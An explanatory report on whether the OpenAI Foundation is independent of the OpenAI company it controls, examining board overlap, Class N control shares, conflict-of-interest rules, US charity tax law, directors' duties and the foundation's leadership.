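# How to Test Whether a Foundation Funded by an AI Company Is Independent: Conflict-of-Interest Policies and Published Audits

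## What is an AI-company-funded foundation, and what would make it independent?

An AI-company-funded foundation is a charity funded by a business that builds or sells artificial intelligence. The funding can be cash, company shares, or free software and staff time, and the charity passes it on in grants to community groups, medical researchers or academics who study AI itself. The largest is the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit behind the maker of ChatGPT, which came to hold about a quarter of the company's shares in October 2025. On paper, it is the richest charity in the United States.

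That wealth makes an old question about corporate philanthropy more pressing: whom does a foundation serve when the public's interest conflicts with the company's? Orson Aguilar is a leader of Eyes on OpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 organisations. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026), he asked whether it was a true foundation or "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk", referring to the company's chief executive. To answer him, we need to know who owns and appoints whom, and we need a definition of independence that requires more than a separate name.

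### Three ways AI companies fund charity

In the rarest arrangement, a foundation owns shares in the company and controls it. The OpenAI Foundation is the example in AI. This arrangement is more common in Europe, where, for example, Denmark's Novo Nordisk Foundation controls the drug company Novo Nordisk.

A company controls its own giving arm. Google.org is the philanthropic arm of Google, and a Google vice president, Maggie Johnson, runs it. Google.org and Google's employees have given nearly $6 billion since 2004, along with more than $18 billion in donated products, according to the *2025 Google.org Impact Report* (2025). Johnson said in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Two Decades In, Google.org Reimagines Its Role in the A.I. Era* (2024) that the new focus on AI was an attempt to "align it with what's important for the company". Most people would expect that of a corporate department,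 but it creates a difficulty when Google.org also pays for research on AI policy. In *Supporting new research on the impacts of AI*, Johnson (2026) announced $15 million for think tanks and universities, which brought that programme to over $35 million, and described its purpose as supporting "independent thinkers".

Companies can also pay into a fund that somebody else runs, or that several of them share. The UK government's AI Security Institute created one such fund, The Alignment Project, which has more than £27 million for research on making AI systems act as their developers intend. Its backers include OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business, along with several governments and charities. OpenAI put in $7.5 million, about a fifth of the total, and stated in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its money would not influence how the fund selects projects.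 Having an outside operator makes that promise easier to believe, but some ties remain. For example, Zico Kolter, a director of the OpenAI Foundation, is one of the fund's expert advisers.

Outside management may not last, either. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, with several philanthropic partners, support a pool of just over $10 million for safety research. The Meridian Institute, an outside organisation, administered the pool at first. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Frontier Model Forum, the four companies' own industry body, has managed the money directly since then, according to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund*.

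### How OpenAI's structure works

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit research lab. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to raise the money that large AI models require. *In new piece, Professor Alnoor Ebrahim explores OpenAI's corporate shift* reports that Microsoft invested $1 billion at first and more than $13 billion by 2024, in return for a share of profits capped at 100 times its initial investment. It also reports that in late 2024 investors put in another $6.6 billion on condition that the money would turn into debt unless OpenAI became a more conventional company, with ordinary shares and no cap.

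OpenAI's first restructuring plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, supervise charities in their states, and they pressed for changes. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI then proposed to keep the nonprofit in control. In October 2025, the two offices allowed the revised plan to proceed under a list of conditions, which this report calls the restructuring agreements.

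The nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation. It sits above OpenAI Group PBC, which employs the engineers, sells the products and takes the investors' money. A public benefit corporation, or PBC, is a for-profit company whose charter also commits it to a stated public purpose. OpenAI Group has the same purpose as the foundation, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI roughly as capable as people in all areas) benefits all of humanity. Ebrahim points out that a PBC's own board decides how to weigh its public purpose against profit and what to report about it.

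According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the foundation's 26% stake in the company was worth about $130 billion at closing. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The foundation also holds a warrant, a right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

The foundation's control comes from a special class of share, Class N, rather than from its 26% stake. According to the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), Class N shares give the foundation's board the sole right to appoint the company's directors. The company also needs the foundation's written approval to sell itself or change its stated mission. An investor with 27% of the ordinary shares still cannot appoint a single director, so Ebrahim conflates ownership with control when concluding from the minority stake that the nonprofit gave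 up nearly three-quarters of its control. Not For Private Gain, a group of critics of the restructuring, makes a narrower criticism that holds up better, noting that only the foundation can appoint the company's directors but others can also remove them.

The nonprofit also kept the power, through its Safety and Security Committee, to demand changes to a model or halt its release. The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board.

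The foundation is the company's legal parent, so in principle the concern should be the company's independence from the foundation. But nearly all the foundation's wealth is company stock, and nine of its eleven directors also sit on the company's board, based on OpenAI's published list and the appointments of July and September 2026. OpenAI defends the overlap as a way to "avoid fragmented governance". Ebrahim, writing when all but one of the directors served on both boards, found it hard to see how they might oversee themselves. Since then the foundation has gained only one more director without a seat on the company's board, so if it wanted to replace that board, most of its directors would still be voting on their own seats.

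Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined the foundation's board in September 2026, becoming the second director, after Kolter, to serve only on that board.

The OpenAI Foundation began 2025 with about $14 million and ended it with about $167 billion, more than Harvard University or the Gates Foundation holds. These figures come from a New York Times report of 1 December 2026, excerpted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), on the foundation's first tax return since the restructuring. The foundation gave about $41 million to over 200 organisations in 2025, or roughly 25 cents for every $1,000 it held in December. The comparison is a little unfair, because the foundation received its shares only in late October and cannot spend shares in an unlisted company until it finds a buyer. By early December 2026, it had approved $1 billion in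 grant commitments over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026). Despite its name, the foundation is legally a public charity, as Ellen Aprill explains in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?*, so the stricter rules for private foundations don't apply to it.

### What independence means

The OpenAI Foundation describes itself as "a separate nonprofit organization", and legally it is one. That legal status determines who authorizes its payments, but not how those people would behave under pressure, which is what most critics mean by independence.

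A more useful definition is that a foundation is independent of a company if it would make the same decision whether or not that decision cost the company money. Suppose the Safety and Security Committee has evidence that a new model is dangerous, but a six-month delay would wipe out a large part of the company's revenue for the year. An independent committee would delay the model if it would have done so on the same evidence with no revenue at risk. Similarly, an independent foundation would fund a good study of whether chatbots harm teenagers even if the likely findings would hurt the company's sales.

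The decisions that show whether a foundation is independent are those in which its mission conflicts with the company's revenue, and outsiders seldom see them. Most decisions don't help. A public dataset for medical research, for example, may both serve patients and please the company, so a foundation that funds one could be independent or captive. Opposing the company for the sake of it doesn't make a foundation more independent either.

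Catherine Bracy, who runs the nonprofit TechEquity, expects the foundation to fail the test. "They're never going to make a decision that is bad for the company," she told Vox's *OpenAI accidentally built one of the world's richest charities. Now what?* (2026). One well-documented decision that seriously hurt the company would refute her forecast. A long period without such a decision would be harder to interpret, because the foundation may never have faced a choice that called for one.

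The definition faces a serious objection. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, argued in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025) that the company's success raises the value of the foundation's shares and so pays for more philanthropy. On that view, a loss to the company is also a loss to the charity, and a conscientious director should count it. The objection has some force for ordinary business decisions but much less for safety and security. On those matters, the restructuring agreements allow the company's directors to consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests, which comes close to writing the counterfactual test into the company's charter. The foundation is a stockholder, so on a plain reading the company's directors may not consider its gains either. No equivalent rule covers grants and budgets, where the foundation's directors have only a general duty to further the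 mission with loyalty and care.

Outsiders can rarely observe what a foundation would have decided without the company's influence, so they tend to look at whether the people who make its decisions answer to the company or gain from its success. If they do neither, the foundation has structural independence. This makes independent decisions more likely but doesn't guarantee them, because a director with no ties to the company may still admire it too much to oppose it.

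### Where dependence gets in

A foundation can depend on the company that funds it through its board, leadership, endowment or grants. Directors who also serve the company bring its concerns into the foundation's meetings. Senior staff can do the same. Newsday reported in March 2026 that OpenAI's foundation was making Wojciech Zaremba, one of the few OpenAI co-founders still working for the company, a programme head. OpenAI must also supply the foundation with staff, technology and other support free of charge. If the two disagree about how much the foundation reasonably needs, the foundation's board decides. This protects the foundation, but a charity that borrows its experts from the company may come to see problems as the company does.

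If a foundation's endowment is made of company shares, its future budget depends on how well the company does, whoever sits on the board. Company influence is hardest to see in grantmaking. One of the OpenAI Foundation's three programmes aims to help communities worldwide benefit from AI, and a grant from it could do a great deal of good while also winning the company future customers. If staff quietly turn down a proposal because it would embarrass the company, there is no public record of it.

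These routes involve two kinds of conflict of interest. An individual conflict is a personal interest of one director, officer or employee. Christiano has one because he is also a senior technical adviser at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates advanced models, including for national security risks. Helping the government judge OpenAI's models while sitting on the OpenAI Foundation's board would divide his loyalties, so in his government role he will recuse himself from all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations. His colleagues can do that work without him.

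An institutional conflict belongs to the organisation itself, and the foundation's shareholding is the obvious example. At the end of 2025 its shares were worth about $140 billion, excluding its rights to further shares. A safety decision that lowered the company's value by 1% would have cost the foundation about $1.4 billion, some 34 times what it gave away that year. Every director faces that loss on the foundation's behalf, including those with no personal stake in the company, and if they all withdrew from the decision, nobody would be left to make it.

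### Conflict-of-interest policies and audits

A conflict-of-interest policy is a set of written rules under which insiders declare their outside interests and the others decide what to do about them, usually by keeping the conflicted person out of the discussion and the vote. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) encourages charities to adopt one to guard against people in authority benefiting privately, or appearing to, according to its *Form 1023* pages. The IRS's *Sample Conflict of Interest Policy* (2024) covers deals that might benefit "the private interest of an officer or director". Such a policy suits a case where a director's firm wants a contract from the charity, but a charity whose main asset is at stake in its own decision has a different problem and needs other remedies.

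In an audit, an outsider compares an organisation's records with a standard and reports the result. In a financial-statement audit, an accountant gives an opinion on whether the accounts present the finances fairly under a set of accounting rules. The accountant could approve the foundation's $167 billion valuation without examining why the foundation made any particular grant. In a compliance audit, the examiner checks whether people followed stated rules, such as whether every director with a declared interest left the room before the vote. California's memorandum commits OpenAI to "robust" conflict-of-interest policies and to an audit and risk committee at the company, but it does not require the foundation to publish a compliance audit.

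## What does the law already require of a foundation tied to a company?

US tax law sets different rules for private foundations and public charities, but it doesn't require either to have a conflict-of-interest policy. Congress wrote strict rules for private foundations in 1969, partly because it suspected rich families of using charities to keep control of their companies. It left public charities with looser rules, reasoning that an organisation that must keep raising money from many people already has outsiders watching it. The OpenAI Foundation gets the looser rules, although it raises almost nothing from the public and controls a company.

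### The rules for private foundations

The rule against self-dealing is close to a total ban. A private foundation may not buy from, sell to, lend to or rent from its insiders, whom the tax code calls "disqualified persons". These include its directors, officers and major donors, their close relatives, and businesses in which they hold more than 35% of the votes. The ban applies even when the price is fair. A major donor who rents the foundation an office at half the market rate still owes a penalty tax. The main exceptions are reasonable pay for professional work, and goods or services that an insider supplies for free. The free staff and technology that OpenAI must give its foundation would therefore probably be legal even under this rule.

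A private foundation and its insiders together also may generally hold no more than 20% of a company's voting stock, so if the directors and donors own 8%, the foundation may own 12%. According to Longterm Wiki's *IRS*, a summary of the tax agency's guidance, the limit rises to 35% if unrelated people have effective control of the company, and a foundation can keep a stake of up to 2% in any case. A foundation that exceeds the limit owes 10% of the value of the excess, and 200% if it still doesn't sell.

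The law gives a foundation five years to sell shares it received as a gift or bequest. The IRS can add five more years if the gift was unusually large or complicated. Rutgers' *Foundation Granted Additional Time to Sell Excess Business Holdings* (2025) reproduces a ruling that gave one foundation this extension.

The holdings limit does more than any other private-foundation rule to reduce institutional conflict, because it stops a foundation from running a company whose profits it depends on. But it limits only how much of the company the foundation can own, so a foundation with 15% of a very large company could obey the rule while keeping its whole endowment in that stock.

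A private foundation must also pay out roughly 5% of its investment assets each year, mostly in grants. If it falls short, it owes a 30% tax on the shortfall, and a further 100% tax if it still doesn't pay out the missing amount.

### The rules for public charities

A public charity can do business with its insiders as long as they don't receive more value than they give. Insiders may not siphon off its income, which lawyers call private inurement. The charity also may not give any private party, insider or not, more than an incidental benefit. A charity with a for-profit arm therefore can't transfer assets to the business, or otherwise benefit the business's investors, for less than fair market value, as the lawyer Jesse Finfrock explained in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Example Is Lesson for Nonprofit Tandem Entity Formation* (2024).

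The penalty for breaking these rules used to be the loss of the charity's tax exemption, which hurts the charity more than the person who took the money. In 1996, Congress added a tax on the insider. Someone who receives an "excess benefit", such as a salary well above the market rate, owes 25% of the excess, and another 200% if they don't pay the excess back. Managers who knowingly approve the deal owe 10% of the excess, up to $20,000 per deal. The tax applies to anyone who had substantial influence over the charity in the previous five years. Finfrock adds that shares issued by a related business count as part of an insider's pay.

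Directors can protect a deal by following three steps. Only people with no conflict of interest in the deal may approve it. They must look at comparable data, such as what similar organisations pay for the same job, and write down their reasons at the time. The IRS must then presume the price is fair unless it finds evidence to the contrary.

In OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024, the nonprofit reported following these steps for its top official's pay but not for its other officers' pay. It also reported no loans or grants to directors or their relatives, and no business deals with them. Those answers were easy to give because the nonprofit had about $14 million and one employee, and it paid its officers only $12,933. Related organisations paid its current and former directors and officers about $1.55 million, including the fees of all eight directors listed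 as independent on the return. The form's definition of "independent" allows reasonable directors' fees, even when they come from the business that the directors are supposed to oversee.

The rule against private benefit also encourages a charity to keep control when it goes into business with investors. *Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries* (Aprill, Loui and Horwitz, 2024) describes an IRS ruling on a university's teacher-training venture with a video company. Each side owned half and chose three of the six directors, but the university alone approved the curriculum, the materials and the instructors. The IRS concluded that the venture served the university's educational purpose and didn't endanger its exemption. In a 2003 case about a hospital partnership, a federal appeals court presumed that a venture mainly serves the charity's purpose if the charity retains control. Neither decision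 strictly governs OpenAI, whose business is now a corporation, but OpenAI's nonprofit took much the same approach in its earlier partnership agreement, which put charitable purposes ahead of investors' profits.

| | Private foundation | Public charity |
|---|---|---|
| Deals with insiders | Illegal even at a fair price, with exceptions such as reasonable pay | Legal at a fair price |
| Tax on an insider who breaks the rule | 10% of the amount involved for each year, then 200% | 25% of the excess benefit, then 200% |
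| Stake in a business | Usually 20% of voting stock, less insiders' shares | No general limit |
| Yearly payout | About 5% of investment assets | No minimum |
| Tax on investment income | 1.39% | Usually none |

### Why the OpenAI Foundation is a public charity

OpenAI (2025) told California's attorney general that its founders set up a public charity in 2015 because they believed it was the most effective way to pursue their mission. Aprill concludes that the nonprofit still qualifies as a public charity, although some commentators speculated that it had become a private foundation when it took the name OpenAI Foundation in 2025. A charity of this kind keeps its status by showing where its money comes from.

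Under the usual test, at least a third of a charity's support over five years must come from the public. From 2020 to 2024, OpenAI's nonprofit received about $7.7 million in contributions and $1.2 million in interest and similar income, so it reported public support of 86.75%. Gifts from any one private donor count as public only up to 2% of total support, or about $177,000 here. This cap doesn't apply to gifts from government or other publicly supported charities. The nonprofit subtracted nothing for larger gifts, which implies that any it counted came from those sources.

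A charity can own $167 billion of rights in one company and still qualify as publicly supported because the test leaves out capital gains. If the shares double in value, or the foundation sells some at a profit, the percentage doesn't change. Receiving the shares in October 2025 probably didn't change it either, because the foundation was exchanging its old rights in the business for new ones. The IRS can also let a charity leave a large one-off gift out of the calculation, as it did in a ruling covered in Bloomberg Tax's *IRS Issues PLR Determining Unusual Grant Exclusion for Public Support* (2026).

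Dividends and interest do count, though, and could become a problem. If the foundation sold $10 billion of shares and put the money in bonds that paid 4%, it would earn $400 million a year in interest and need at least $200 million a year in public support to meet the one-third minimum. A fallback test lowers the minimum to 10% for charities that can show other signs of serving the public, but the foundation would still need about $44 million a year. The nonprofit received $4,433 in contributions in 2024. The $5 million it received in 2023 will count toward its average until it drops out of the five-year window in 2028.

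Unless the foundation raises a lot of money from the public or qualifies in some other way, the test gives it an awkward incentive to leave its wealth in the company. Shares that pay no dividend don't threaten its status, but a safer portfolio of bonds would.

### What a 5% payout would look like

If the OpenAI Foundation were a private foundation and the 5% rule applied to all the assets it reported at the end of 2025, it would have to pay out about $8.4 billion a year. Wiss' *OpenAI Launches Nonprofit Foundation for AI Initiatives*, citing Reuters, reported in March 2026 that OpenAI had committed to spend at least $1 billion through the foundation over the next year. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Nonprofit Names Leaders, Aims to Spend $1 Billion in 2026* (2026) described the $1 billion as a plan for the calendar year. The hypothetical payout is more than eight times that amount.

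That figure is only an illustration, because the law uses average values over the year instead of the value on 31 December. About $26.8 billion of the total is rights to further shares, and without them the 5% would come to $7 billion. A private foundation can also count reasonable running costs towards its payout, carry forward what it overpaid in earlier years, and wait until the end of the following year to pay. The details can take years to settle. EY (2026) describes an IRS ruling that let one foundation recalculate its payouts for past years, including years that were otherwise closed. The foundation had leased property to a charity for a nominal rent and argued that it should have counted the property towards its payout.

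A larger uncertainty for OpenAI is whether its foundation's shares in the company count when the 5% payout is calculated. Assets that a foundation uses directly for charitable work are excluded, and OpenAI could argue that the shares qualify for this exclusion because the foundation uses them to steer the development of AI. If the IRS agreed, the required payout could fall to almost nothing. If the IRS exempted half the assets, the foundation would still have to pay out about four times what it planned to spend.

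The comparison is also harsh on an organisation that was still hiring its senior staff in March 2026. Few charities could spend $8 billion well in their first full year. By December, the foundation had approved $1 billion in commitments, but a commitment generally counts under the 5% rule only when the money is paid out. A comparison will be more informative in a few years, once the foundation has had time to build a staff and sell shares, though public-charity law will not require it to spend faster even then.

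### What directors owe a charity that controls a business

The tax rules mostly concern money going to the wrong people. They barely address a director who takes nothing for themselves but always sides with the company. State law covers that conduct by giving charity directors a duty of care and a duty of loyalty. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves and supervise the people who run the organisation. The duty of loyalty requires them to put the charity's interests ahead of their own and anyone else's.

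In an ordinary company, directors owe these duties to the corporation and its stockholders. A charity has no owners, and Aprill and colleagues explain that its directors owe their duties to the organisation in light of its charitable purposes. For the OpenAI Foundation, a valuable shareholding matters only as a means to its mission. A director can accept Bret Taylor's argument that a richer company pays for more philanthropy. But to act on it loyally, the director must believe that the extra money would do more for the mission than the decision given up to earn it, such as delaying a dangerous model.

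The duty can be demanding. In Chicago Booth Review's *Profit or Purpose?* (2025), Rose Chan Loui recalled a remark attributed to Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, that shutting OpenAI down might be the right way to serve the purpose. Directors of an ordinary technology company would not normally have to consider that while the business was thriving.

The OpenAI board's attempt to fire Sam Altman in November 2023 is the best-known test of these duties. The directors who voted to remove him said they could no longer supervise the company effectively. Aprill and colleagues argue that, if the public accounts are right, those directors were acting responsibly, because their job was to check whether he was running the business for its charitable purpose. The directors had the legal power to put the mission first, but almost all of the company's employees then threatened to quit. Many of them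 had a financial interest in the company, which was worth more than $80 billion. Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had voted against him left the board.

When Aprill and colleagues wrote, the nonprofit's board managed the whole business. Most of its directors now also sit on the company's separate board, and Delaware's highest court held in *Weinberger v. UOP* (1983) that someone with two directorships owes undiminished loyalty to each. This causes less trouble on safety and security, because the restructuring agreements require the company's directors to consider only the mission. Dual loyalty is harder to manage when the two organisations' interests differ, for example if the foundation wants to sell shares quickly and the company wants to protect its share price. Delaware law lets disinterested directors approve a deal in which others have a conflict, but only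 two of the foundation's directors don't sit on the company's board.

It is also hard to prove that a director has broken these duties. A court could easily check whether a subsidiary had paid its parent charity a fixed share of its profits, but Aprill and colleagues point out that there is no comparable measure of whether AI development is serving humanity. Courts also give directors wide latitude over decisions they make in good faith and with reasonable care.

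The penalties are uncertain too. In the same Chicago Booth Review interview, the economist Luigi Zingales asked what would happen to a director who violated the duty to humanity. Chan Loui answered that an attorney general could remove the board and that the directors could be sued, though insurance would probably cover them unless they had been totally negligent. When Zingales asked what the duty was worth without a penalty, Chan Loui replied, "No teeth, right?" According to a 2026 Fortune commentary on OpenAI's planned stock-market listing, ordinary investors would probably bear the cost of any eventual legal reckoning instead of the foundation's board.

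### Should the private-foundation rules apply anyway?

One can reasonably argue that the OpenAI Foundation should be treated as a private foundation, because its wealth comes from one company, it has almost no public donors to answer to, and most of its directors also direct that company. Congress had this sort of arrangement in mind in 1969. Reclassification would bring a minimum payout and a much stricter rule on insider deals. It wouldn't resolve Aprill's concerns about some of the rules that already apply to both public charities and private foundations.

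The main objection is that the holdings limit on private foundations would make the foundation give up control of the company, even though such control helps a public charity defend its tax exemption. Treasury regulations measure voting stock by the power to elect directors. Only the foundation's Class N shares carry that power, so the IRS would probably treat the foundation as holding all the voting stock, five times the limit. The foundation would have to give up Class N shares, and selling its 26% stake instead wouldn't help.

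Losing that control would also conflict with the charity's purpose. An article in ProMarket argued that the nonprofit's primary purpose was to control how OpenAI developed AI, and that turning it into a typical corporate foundation would abandon that purpose. In Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Conversion Sheds Nonprofit Purpose Without Justification* (2025), Chan Loui and Jill Horwitz wrote that a charity may abandon its purposes only under specific conditions, which OpenAI probably didn't meet. Both pieces were about OpenAI's abandoned first restructuring plan, but a tax rule that forced the foundation to give up control would have much the same result.

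However, control is only worth protecting if the foundation would use it against the company's interests. Chan Loui has suggested separating the nonprofit from OpenAI altogether and giving it the full value of its assets. An independent foundation, she said, could even decide that a rival such as Anthropic was doing a better job and fund it. The disagreement is about whether the foundation can do more good by governing OpenAI or by spending its fortune. Forcing the foundation to give up control would be a serious loss if its board would halt a dangerous model, but if the board would never do so, the public would be better off with an independent grantmaker.

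The holdings limit might not apply this strictly. A private foundation may own a business whose work is itself charitable, and OpenAI could argue that the company qualifies because it shares the foundation's mission. It would have to convince the IRS that selling chatbot subscriptions is substantially related to a charitable purpose, apart from the money it brings in. That would be hard for a company owned mostly by outside investors and employees.

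Lawmakers could also borrow the private foundation rules that require a minimum payout and ban most deals with insiders, and apply them to the OpenAI Foundation without limiting its Class N shares. Congress set a precedent for allowing control on conditions in 2018, when it created an exception to the holdings limit for foundations such as the one that owns Newman's Own, the food company that gives away its profits. A private foundation can own all of a company's voting stock if it didn't buy the shares, if all the company's profits go to charity, and if the two are run independently. OpenAI couldn't use this exception, because its other shareholders expect a share of the profits. But lawmakers could apply the exception's test of independence more widely. It requires that most of the foundation's directors not be directors or officers of the company. For the OpenAI Foundation to pass with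 its current eleven directors, four of the nine who sit on both boards would have to leave the company's board.

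## Who should govern and lead the foundation?

On a structurally independent board, most members have no job, board seat, shares or major contracts with the company, and the company can't choose or remove them. The board also hires its own chief executive and has lawyers and staff who don't report to the company. Counting how many directors also sit on the company's board, as under the Newman's Own exception, is an incomplete test, because a director with no seat at the company can still depend on it for business, information or the foundation seat itself.

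### Who appoints and removes the directors

The OpenAI Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, but investors can also remove them. Investors need a two-thirds vote of the shares and can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). That limit is three of the nine directors, and the foundation would choose their replacements. If the foundation voted its 26% stake against a removal, investors would need about 90% of all the other shares. Investors can therefore punish a director who puts the mission ahead of profit, but it would be difficult.

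The larger gap is that the California Attorney General's memorandum has no rule about who chooses the foundation's own directors. In a nonprofit without voting members, the sitting directors usually fill vacancies themselves. If the OpenAI Foundation works this way, the nine dual directors have the votes to decide who replaces the other two.

Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora, is the only current director besides Sam Altman who was on the board when it tried to fire Altman in November 2023. The others joined knowing what had happened to directors who opposed Altman, though that doesn't necessarily make them loyal to him.

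### How many directors serve only the foundation

When the restructuring closed in October 2025, Kolter, who runs Carnegie Mellon University's machine learning department, was the only director who served solely on the foundation's board. The memorandum required at least one current nonprofit director besides the chair of the Safety and Security Committee to serve only on the nonprofit's board within a year. OpenAI said a second director would "transition" to serving only the foundation.

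Nobody had made that move by July 2026, when the foundation added two more dual directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince. Christiano joined the foundation's board and its Safety and Security Committee on 9 September, about seven weeks before the deadline, but has no vote at the company.

Whether Christiano's appointment satisfies the memorandum depends on what "current" means. If it means a director in October 2025, he doesn't count, and one of the directors from that time still had to leave the company's board. If it means anyone serving when the deadline arrived, he counts. The OpenAI Foundation linked his appointment to its commitments to the attorneys general but didn't say that it fulfilled this one.

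There is a good case for the looser reading, because critics had asked for a new director with relevant expertise. But the two readings lead to different boards. In June 2026, seven of the foundation's eight directors were dual directors. Making one of them foundation-only would have brought the foundation-only share of the board to two of eight, or 25%. After the three appointments, the share was two of eleven, or 18%.

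Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, working on how to make AI systems act as people intend. He holds no OpenAI equity, but he signed the company's standard exit agreement when he left. Readers pressed him about its non-disparagement terms, which he had not discussed publicly before. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of catastrophe at 15% over three years and wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce it to an acceptable level. He asked the world to judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

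A director who publishes that estimate seems more likely than most to vote for a delay. Some readers still feared that the role would compromise his independence. One resigned from Constellation, a research community where Christiano is influential, and argued that Christiano's tie to OpenAI would keep him from speaking honestly about AI companies. Another thought it reasonable for some people to give up speaking freely in public in exchange for influence inside a powerful institution, as long as others stayed outside. For a board seat, that exchange makes sense only if the director can change decisions, and two directors out of eleven would need other members' votes to do that.

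### Who decides whether a director is independent

The memorandum requires a majority of the company's directors to be independent, but sets no such requirement for the foundation's board. An independent director can't be an employee or manager, or have a relationship or interest that, "in the determination of the PBC Board", could compromise their judgment. The company's board therefore decides whether its own members are independent, and it doesn't need outside approval.

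Whether the company has the required majority of independent directors depends heavily on how strictly the board defines independence. Altman is the only company director who works for OpenAI, so eight of the nine are independent if only employment counts. Not For Private Gain (2026) found that six of the nine had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. If all those ties were disqualifying, only three directors would be independent, too few for a majority.

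| Foundation director | Joined | On the company's board? | Business ties listed by Not For Private Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam D'Angelo | 2018 | Yes | Runs Quora, whose Poe service is a major OpenAI customer |
| Bret Taylor (chair) | 2023 | Yes | Runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models |
| Sam Altman | Returned in 2024 | Yes | Runs OpenAI and invests in some of its partners and suppliers |
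| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | 2024 | Yes | None |
| Nicole Seligman | 2024 | Yes | None |
| Paul Nakasone | 2024 | Yes | None |
| Zico Kolter | 2024 | No | None |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | 2025 | Yes | His investment firm is a partner in a $30 billion AI data-centre fund |
| David Vélez | July 2026 | Yes | Runs the digital bank Nubank, an OpenAI customer |
| Robin Vince | July 2026 | Yes | Runs the financial company BNY, an OpenAI customer |
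| Paul Christiano | September 2026 | No | Joined after the list appeared |

The appointments of Vélez and Vince show how easily a board can miss this kind of tie, or decide that it doesn't matter. OpenAI's website features both of their firms as customers. The OpenAI Foundation's announcement covered their careers and philanthropy but didn't mention that relationship. Taylor said in the announcement that their experience would be invaluable "as OpenAI serves more businesses and people around the world", which is a better reason to appoint someone to a company than to a charity.

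Buying from OpenAI is a milder conflict than owning its shares, because a customer doesn't gain when the share price rises. A customer such as a bank may even want more caution, since it has much to lose from an unreliable model. But if the foundation held back a model that one of these firms planned to use, that firm's chief executive would bear part of the loss.

### Should the two boards overlap?

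OpenAI defends the overlap as a way for its mission and commercial success to "advance together". The best practical argument for it is that directors who sit on both boards see the company's budgets and product plans before they are final, while a director who attends only the foundation's meetings may learn little beyond what the company's managers pass on.

*When Are Outside Directors Effective?* (Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas, 2010) examines US companies that had to add outside directors under new regulations. Performance improved where outsiders could easily learn about the business and worsened where they couldn't. An AI developer probably belongs in the second group, because its research is secret and its products change every few months.

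But this is a reason to give foundation directors access to the company, and they don't need a vote on its board for that. The memorandum already lets the safety committee's chair attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees. The chair also receives everything the company's directors regularly get, plus anything else they receive about safety. Christiano is also a non-voting observer, although the memorandum guarantees this access only to the chair. If every foundation-only director had the same right, they could be well informed without owing the company any loyalty.

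Having the same people on both boards also makes control quicker, because the foundation doesn't have to replace the company's directors to change a policy. Since the two organisations share a mission, a dual director should in theory work towards the same end on both boards. This holds best for safety and security, where the company's directors may consider only the mission. On pricing, lobbying or a share sale, they can also weigh investors' returns, so a dual director may owe different duties to the foundation and the company.

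Not For Private Gain argues that if the dual directors end up loyal mainly to the company, the foundation's power to appoint and remove them would be "effectively meaningless" and could even do harm by protecting those directors from large shareholders such as Microsoft. The group cites a Financial Times report that in February 2025, while Elon Musk was trying to take over OpenAI, the company considered giving the nonprofit special voting rights. Such rights can help a charity protect its mission, but these would also have helped the existing leadership keep their jobs.

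A limited overlap between the two boards would keep most of the benefits. On a board of eleven, three or four dual directors could explain the company's plans but could not outvote the rest. The nine dual directors now on the board could approve anything the company wanted, even if both foundation-only directors objected.

### Who runs the foundation day to day

Choosing and judging the chief executive is among a nonprofit board's most important jobs. David Schizer, a law professor, made this point as an expert witness for Elon Musk in the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, according to Piedmont Exedra. He added that a board should consider dismissing a chief executive who isn't advancing the mission. His opinion relied on facts that Musk's side still had to prove, but few governance experts would dispute the principle.

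The OpenAI Foundation's board needs to hire someone to run the foundation and be willing to replace the company's board if that board keeps an unsuitable chief executive. Altman has a vote on both boards, so he helps choose who will run the charity that oversees his company. He holds no OpenAI shares, according to Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026), but his job and reputation are at stake.

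The OpenAI Foundation has had no executive director since the restructuring. Taylor announced in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* in March 2026 that the board was looking for one. The post was still vacant when Not For Private Gain reviewed the foundation in September, and the foundation's news page showed no appointment at the start of October. A board of part-time directors has therefore been running one of the world's largest charities as it makes its first big grants.

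A vacancy is better than a rushed appointment from inside the company, but it leaves the staff without a leader who could argue with Taylor or Altman on the foundation's behalf. The board could make the hire more independent by letting Kolter and Christiano lead the search. It could also exclude candidates who hold company shares and set a salary that doesn't depend on the company's value.

The heads of the foundation's main programmes came from different places:

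- Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, runs AI resilience, which covers biosecurity, the safety of AI models and AI's effects on children.
- Anna Makanju, formerly OpenAI's vice president of global impact, runs the programme that helps charities and community groups use AI.
- Jacob Trefethen runs life sciences. He came from the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, where he oversaw more than $500 million in science and health grants.

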